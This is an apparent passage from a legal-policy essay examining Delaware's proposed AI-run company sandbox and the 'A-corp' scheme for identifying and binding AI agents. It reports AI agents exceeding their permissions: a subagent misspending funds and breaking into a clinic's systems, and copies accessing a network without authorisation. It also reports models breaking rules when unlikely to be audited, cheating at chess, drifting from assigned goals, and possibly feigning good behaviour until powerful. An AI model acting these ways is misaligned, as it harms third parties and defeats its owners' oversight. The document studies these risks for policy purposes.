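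A related section probably contains a mistake. It requires the AIC to reimburse its member for liabilities the member incurs in that role, except for breaches of the duties of loyalty and care and for improper payments. It makes no exception for missed contributions, so Alder could argue that, after paying $9.25 million into the AIC, it was entitled to get the money back. No court is likely to accept this, but the drafters should add the exception.

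### The case for the AIC

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that businesses will use autonomous AI even if legislators ban it. If the United States does not provide a supervised legal form, they expect the activity to move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. With an AIC, an injured person would have a definite entity to sue, one with money and a record of what the agent did. They point out that people also objected to the modern corporation when it was new. Testing AICs for a limited time would let legislators see the results before deciding whether to make them permanent.

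The strongest argument for the draft act is the one for holding a trial. The argument that it would give claimants a definite party to pursue is weaker, because the known AI-run businesses mostly have one already. If Andon Labs moved the work of Luna's shop into an AIC, an unpaid supplier might be able to collect only from the AIC, not from Andon Labs. Businesses that want to stay anonymous would have little reason to enter a program that requires them to name their owner, prove their capital and open their records to the state. The sandbox would therefore tend to attract respectable companies that claimants could already find.

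A fairer comparison is with an ordinary LLC. Andon Labs could put its shop in a new LLC with almost no money and let Luna make the decisions. An AIC would give claimants more protection than that, including a capital requirement, limits on paying out profits and the presumption about what the agent knows. It is less clear why a company would choose an AIC. The company would get a firmer defence against the instrumentality and agency arguments, and perhaps some exemptions, but it would take on a top-up duty that might cost it everything it owned. If the courts read that duty literally, few companies with much to lose would apply.

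### Who stands to gain

Delaware earns more than $2 billion a year from taxes and fees on the companies registered there, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues", and that she wanted to be able to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into ordinary law if the tests went well. The trial itself would raise very little, because each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000 and it would take 20,000 of them to raise 1% of $2 billion. The state's financial interest is in what might follow the trial, and in staying ahead of other states that compete for incorporations.

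The Secretary of State promotes the AIC and would also administer the sandbox, chair its committee and set the minimum capital amount. These roles are hard to combine because a low minimum would attract more companies but leave claimants with less to collect. It would be better for an independent body, or a formula in the act itself, to set the minimum.

Norm Ai also has an interest in the plan. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a public-private partnership, led by Norm Ai, that is developing the framework for companies to take part. In an introduction to its own copy of their article, Norm Ai says it is partnering with the state to propose the AIC. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the people making the case for the plan are the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. Companies often help write the laws that affect them, and Norm Ai's expertise may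 be useful. But the state should disclose what Norm Ai is paid, if anything, and whether it could also sell services to companies in the sandbox.

### Criticism from Congress

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). His criticism seems to conflict with Lipton's, because a shield that does not work would not be too generous. But Baker could be right if the shield prevails over the top-up duty, since the importer would lose $9 million, and Lipton could be right if the duty prevails, since Alder would then have almost no shield.

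On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer to request documents about the proposal. TechSpot reports that he asked about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He also warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do about AI. The governor's office told Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter, and no fuller reply is known.

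State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider the proposal until 2027. Because the draft imposes a tax, it needs a three-fifths vote in each chamber, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators.

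## The algorithmic corporation: a proposal to identify and bind AI agents

Delaware's draft assumes that an AIC has one identifiable AI agent. In practice, an agent may divide a task among dozens of copies of itself and models from other companies, some of which run for only a few seconds. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two law professors and a philosopher, argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law cannot govern AI agents until there is a way to tell which agent did what. They propose a new legal person called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run.

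### Which AI did it?

The main example is set in 2030. A householder lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, and sends small Qwen models to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell the householder that the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission, which is a crime. The Qwen models had passed data to and from a mapping service called MeshBoost. Something calling itself a build of Claude approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen models no longer exist.

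Human employees are easy to count because each has one body and usually one set of memories. The number of AI agents can depend on what someone wants to count. Two copies of a model start out identical, but if one has to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, they may compete for the same money. An agent can also keep its name while its owner replaces the model, the instructions and the memory one after another. Outsiders cannot determine how many agents there are by watching them, because two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the writing on these systems assumes an answer without a framework for counting them.

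### Thin and thick identification

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links an AI system's action to a human who made or used the system, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identification picks out AI agents as distinct, lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty can fall on the agent whose behaviour it is meant to change.

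Ayres and Balkin's approach would need only thin identification, because they think humans are always the real parties. Arbel and colleagues reply that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Walmart, it could not reach the person who could most easily have prevented the killings. Likewise, the owner of an AI agent may have chosen and instructed it carefully but be unable to watch every decision it makes.

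They use a pair of twins to explain why the law must also count agents correctly. Suppose Anna gets the blame for whatever either twin does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna can take the blame and pass her money to Betty, so the law has to treat them as one.

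### How an A-corp would work

1. A human forms the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A change of owner takes effect only once it is publicly recorded.
2. The government issues the A-corp a digital key, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a summary by the same three scholars. The key is a secret code that produces signatures other people can check but cannot forge.
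3. The owner gives the key to an AI manager, which can then buy property, sign contracts and conduct lawsuits in the A-corp's name.
4. The manager can issue "tokens", which are limited permissions, to other AI agents. One subagent might be able to read email and another to spend up to $100.
5. Before dealing with a subagent, a seller or bank checks its token against a public registry. A purchase beyond the token's limit fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.

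Anything signed with a valid token would count as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not argue that a subagent was on a frolic, because the law would not recognise anyone inside the A-corp. It also could not rely on a secret restriction like Edison's, because the registry would show what each token allowed.

Thick identification is supposed to follow from self-interest. An agent needs money and computing power to reach any goal, and the A-corp holds both. An agent with the key would give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, give narrow powers to the rest, and audit them all. If it trusted the wrong agent, the two would race to spend the money and the A-corp would fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to act as single agents with coherent goals, without anyone having to work out how many models each contains.

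Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, because some people harmed by AI agents, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never chose to deal with them. They would eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions, and require businesses to check credentials or risk sharing the liability. A lighter version would cover only fields such as finance and healthcare. LoPucki feared that companies run by software would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country could refuse unregistered agents access to its markets and computing power.

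### A subagent that misuses the money

Suppose Nadia owns an A-corp that restocks office kitchens and has $60,000. Its AI manager gives a subagent a token for purchases of up to $100 each, but does not limit total spending or what the subagent may buy. Over a weekend, the subagent makes 300 payments of $95 for computing time and uses it for a project unrelated to kitchens.

Each seller checks the token and finds it valid, so the A-corp must bear the $28,500. A single order for $2,000 would have failed, and all 300 payments would have failed if the manager had limited the token to food suppliers. On Monday the manager revokes the token. The A-corp cannot recover the money, because the sellers supplied what it ordered. If a human employee had spent a company's money this way, the company could at least sue the employee.

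The manager now has $31,500 left for its own goals and a good reason to write narrower tokens. The scheme is meant to put this pressure on the agent with the key, while the subagent loses only its token.

Now suppose the project also broke into a dental clinic's computers and destroyed records that cost $200,000 to restore. The computing company's files show which token paid for the attack, and the registry links the token to the A-corp and to Nadia. But nobody signed for the break-in with the A-corp's certificate, and Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate the A-corp has legally "done nothing". That rule is sensible for contracts, but it would let the A-corp deny responsibility for the break-in. For harm to strangers, the law would need a different rule, such as making an A-corp liable for harm done by whatever runs on computing power it paid for.

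If the clinic wins, it collects $31,500 and loses $168,500, unless Nadia was careless herself or a court pierces the veil.

### Do AI agents respond to losing money?

The proposal depends on AI agents changing their behaviour when the law takes money away. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models adjust to changing payoffs. They add that, to respond this way, an agent only has to act in ways that promote its goals, and does not have to want or fear anything.

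Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest supplier overall. When the instructions only stated the rule, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34% of the time. Five of the twelve models always obeyed under both sets of instructions.

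A calculating agent would make the same change as Gemini, since a small chance of a $2,400 fine costs less on average than paying $2,400 for certain. But in another version the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, so the cheap supplier would probably have cost the company more. Gemini chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, while four models did so every time. That version also described certified suppliers as optional, which may explain part of the result. Even so, a penalty that works on one model may fail on another, and legislators would not know which model an A-corp was using.

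In this experiment the company would have paid the fine, but in a game described in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the agents could lose their own tokens. Players contributed to a shared pot and could pay to punish one another. The possibility of punishment raised humans' final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of AI agents, whatever the size of the model. The A-corp's supporters could fairly reply that game tokens buy nothing, whereas an A-corp needs money to run its models.

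That reply leads to an objection from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who in June 2026 attacked a bill that would let AI agents run "Automated Companies" in Argentina. Harari (2026), in *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, the Italian version of his *Financial Times* article, points out that human executives fear prison as well as bankruptcy. Prison does not deter an AI system, he argues, and one facing bankruptcy might do anything to avoid it. He cites tests in which AI models playing a strong chess program often cheated when they were about to lose.

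The A-corp's proponents reply on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that Argentina's bill lacks a registry, keys and disclosure of owners, and that adding them would turn corporate personhood into "a leash". These additions would help victims find the company, but they don't address Harari's point about bankruptcy. Once Nadia's A-corp owes the clinic more than it has, it loses nothing more by causing another $1 million of damage. Ordinary companies have the same problem, but their managers can still go to prison.

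Revoking a token is more reliable than a fine because it works whether or not the agent responds to incentives. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) likewise translates human punishments into operational restrictions for language-model agents. Such restrictions can prevent further losses but do not compensate anyone for losses already suffered.

### Does the key stay with one set of goals?

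An A-corp might replace its managing model several times a year, and each new model would inherit its predecessor's records. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested a similar handover in a simulated investment fund. They told models to maximise profit, then sent messages urging them to cut emissions instead. Nearly all the newer models kept to profit for 30 rounds. But when they took over from an older model that had given in to the pressure, several also strayed from the profit goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

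Standard versions of two models also had the opposite problem, and kept pursuing the old goal after the researchers changed the official one partway through. If an owner told an A-corp to put safety before profit, its manager might keep putting profit first. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Arbel and colleagues accept that some A-corps will be badly run and expect them to go out of business. But competition removes companies that lose money, and an A-corp that profits by harming people who never find out would survive. Keys can also be stolen, as happened at bZx. If a valid signature is enough to attribute an act to an A-corp, the A-corp would also be liable for purchases a thief makes with its keys.

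### What the owner stands to lose

Arbel and colleagues propose limited liability for the A-corp's owner, both to encourage people to use A-corps and because making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would not deter anything.

Their second reason leaves out the choices an owner makes beforehand. Nadia could not have watched every payment, but she chose the business, decided how much money the agents controlled, and could have bought insurance. If she had to pay for every accident, she would have more reason to make those choices carefully.

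In *Should AIs be people too?* (2026), the policy researcher Mark Brakel raises a related objection to legal personhood for AI in general, warning that a company could set up an AI entity to take risks the company would not take itself, then let the entity fail. This objection applies to an A-corp with very little money. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts should be quick to pierce the corporate veil, and that legislators could abolish limited liability for A-corps if it worked badly.

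Brakel, like LoPucki, worries about copying. An agent could spread its risks by putting each copy in a separate A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage this, but they propose no minimum capital, and services like Meow's already let people form ordinary companies quickly.

Another difficulty is that owners normally want to withdraw profits, which leaves less money for victims and less for the agent to protect. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let agents spend some of the profits on the agents' own goals, as a kind of salary. Few owners are likely to do this unless it clearly improves results.

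### Could A-corps make AI too powerful?

An agent might behave well until its A-corp was rich enough to pursue harmful goals openly. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an agent would seek money even without an A-corp, and that courts can seize money held in a registered company. They also argue that a lawful way to grow rich would make breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps that profited from a stable legal system would help to defend it. The last argument is speculative because A-corps running on the same model might share the same harmful goals.

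A slower danger is that A-corps could come to own much of the economy. The paper responds that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, whereas governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. This response assumes that humans keep political control. Harari points out that Argentina's automated companies would be able to donate to political campaigns, so a law creating A-corps should at least forbid such donations.

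### Rules that need no new entity

Other rules could protect the clinic if Nadia ran the same business through an ordinary LLC. The table covers the case where the LLC is liable and has $31,500 left, and the clinic's loss is $200,000.

| Rule | Who pays once the $31,500 is gone | Clinic's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule, or registration of agents only | Nobody | $168,500 |
| Separate deposit of $100,000 | The LLC, from the deposit | $68,500 |
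| Compulsory insurance of $150,000 | The insurer | $18,500 |
| Strict liability for Nadia personally | Nadia, if she has the money | Nothing |

Registration lets the clinic identify whom to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a version that uses a registered record to attribute an AI agent's conduct to an existing legal person. Other businesses would limit their dealings with an agent that broke its rules, and restore them once it had remedied the violation. The clinic might recover money from Nadia personally if she were the registered person, but it would be no better off if her LLC were.

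A minimum-assets rule provides money but leaves much of it unused. A hundred businesses like Nadia's would have to set aside $10 million between them, even if only one ever caused an accident. The deposit must also be beyond the agents' reach, or a subagent could spend it in $95 payments. Delaware's draft has a minimum capital rule but lets an official set the amount.

Insurance spreads the cost, since each business pays a premium and the insurer pays the victim. The European Parliament suggested insurance for some robots in 2017, modelled on car insurance. Insurers have little experience with AI agents and may charge high premiums or refuse to cover some businesses. An insurer might also refuse to pay on the grounds that the break-in was deliberate. Legislators could require it to pay the clinic first and argue with Nadia's company afterwards. They would also need a fund for victims of uninsured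 agents, like the funds many countries have for victims of uninsured drivers.

Strict liability would make whoever deploys an AI agent pay for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. The clinic would have to show whose agents broke into its computers, but not which subagent did it or what anyone had done wrong. This avoids the hardest part of counting AIs. Product liability, by contrast, falls on those who make the software. The weakness of strict liability is that the deployer may be a company with no money. If the law treats Nadia's LLC as the deployer, the clinic still loses $168,500.

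Strict liability and compulsory insurance therefore work best together, with registration to show who must be insured. All three need only thin identification. An insurer would still be there to pay if the humans were insolvent, abroad or dead when the claim arrived, which is the objection Arbel and colleagues would raise. Before covering Nadia's business, the insurer could also require a limit on what each subagent could spend in a weekend.
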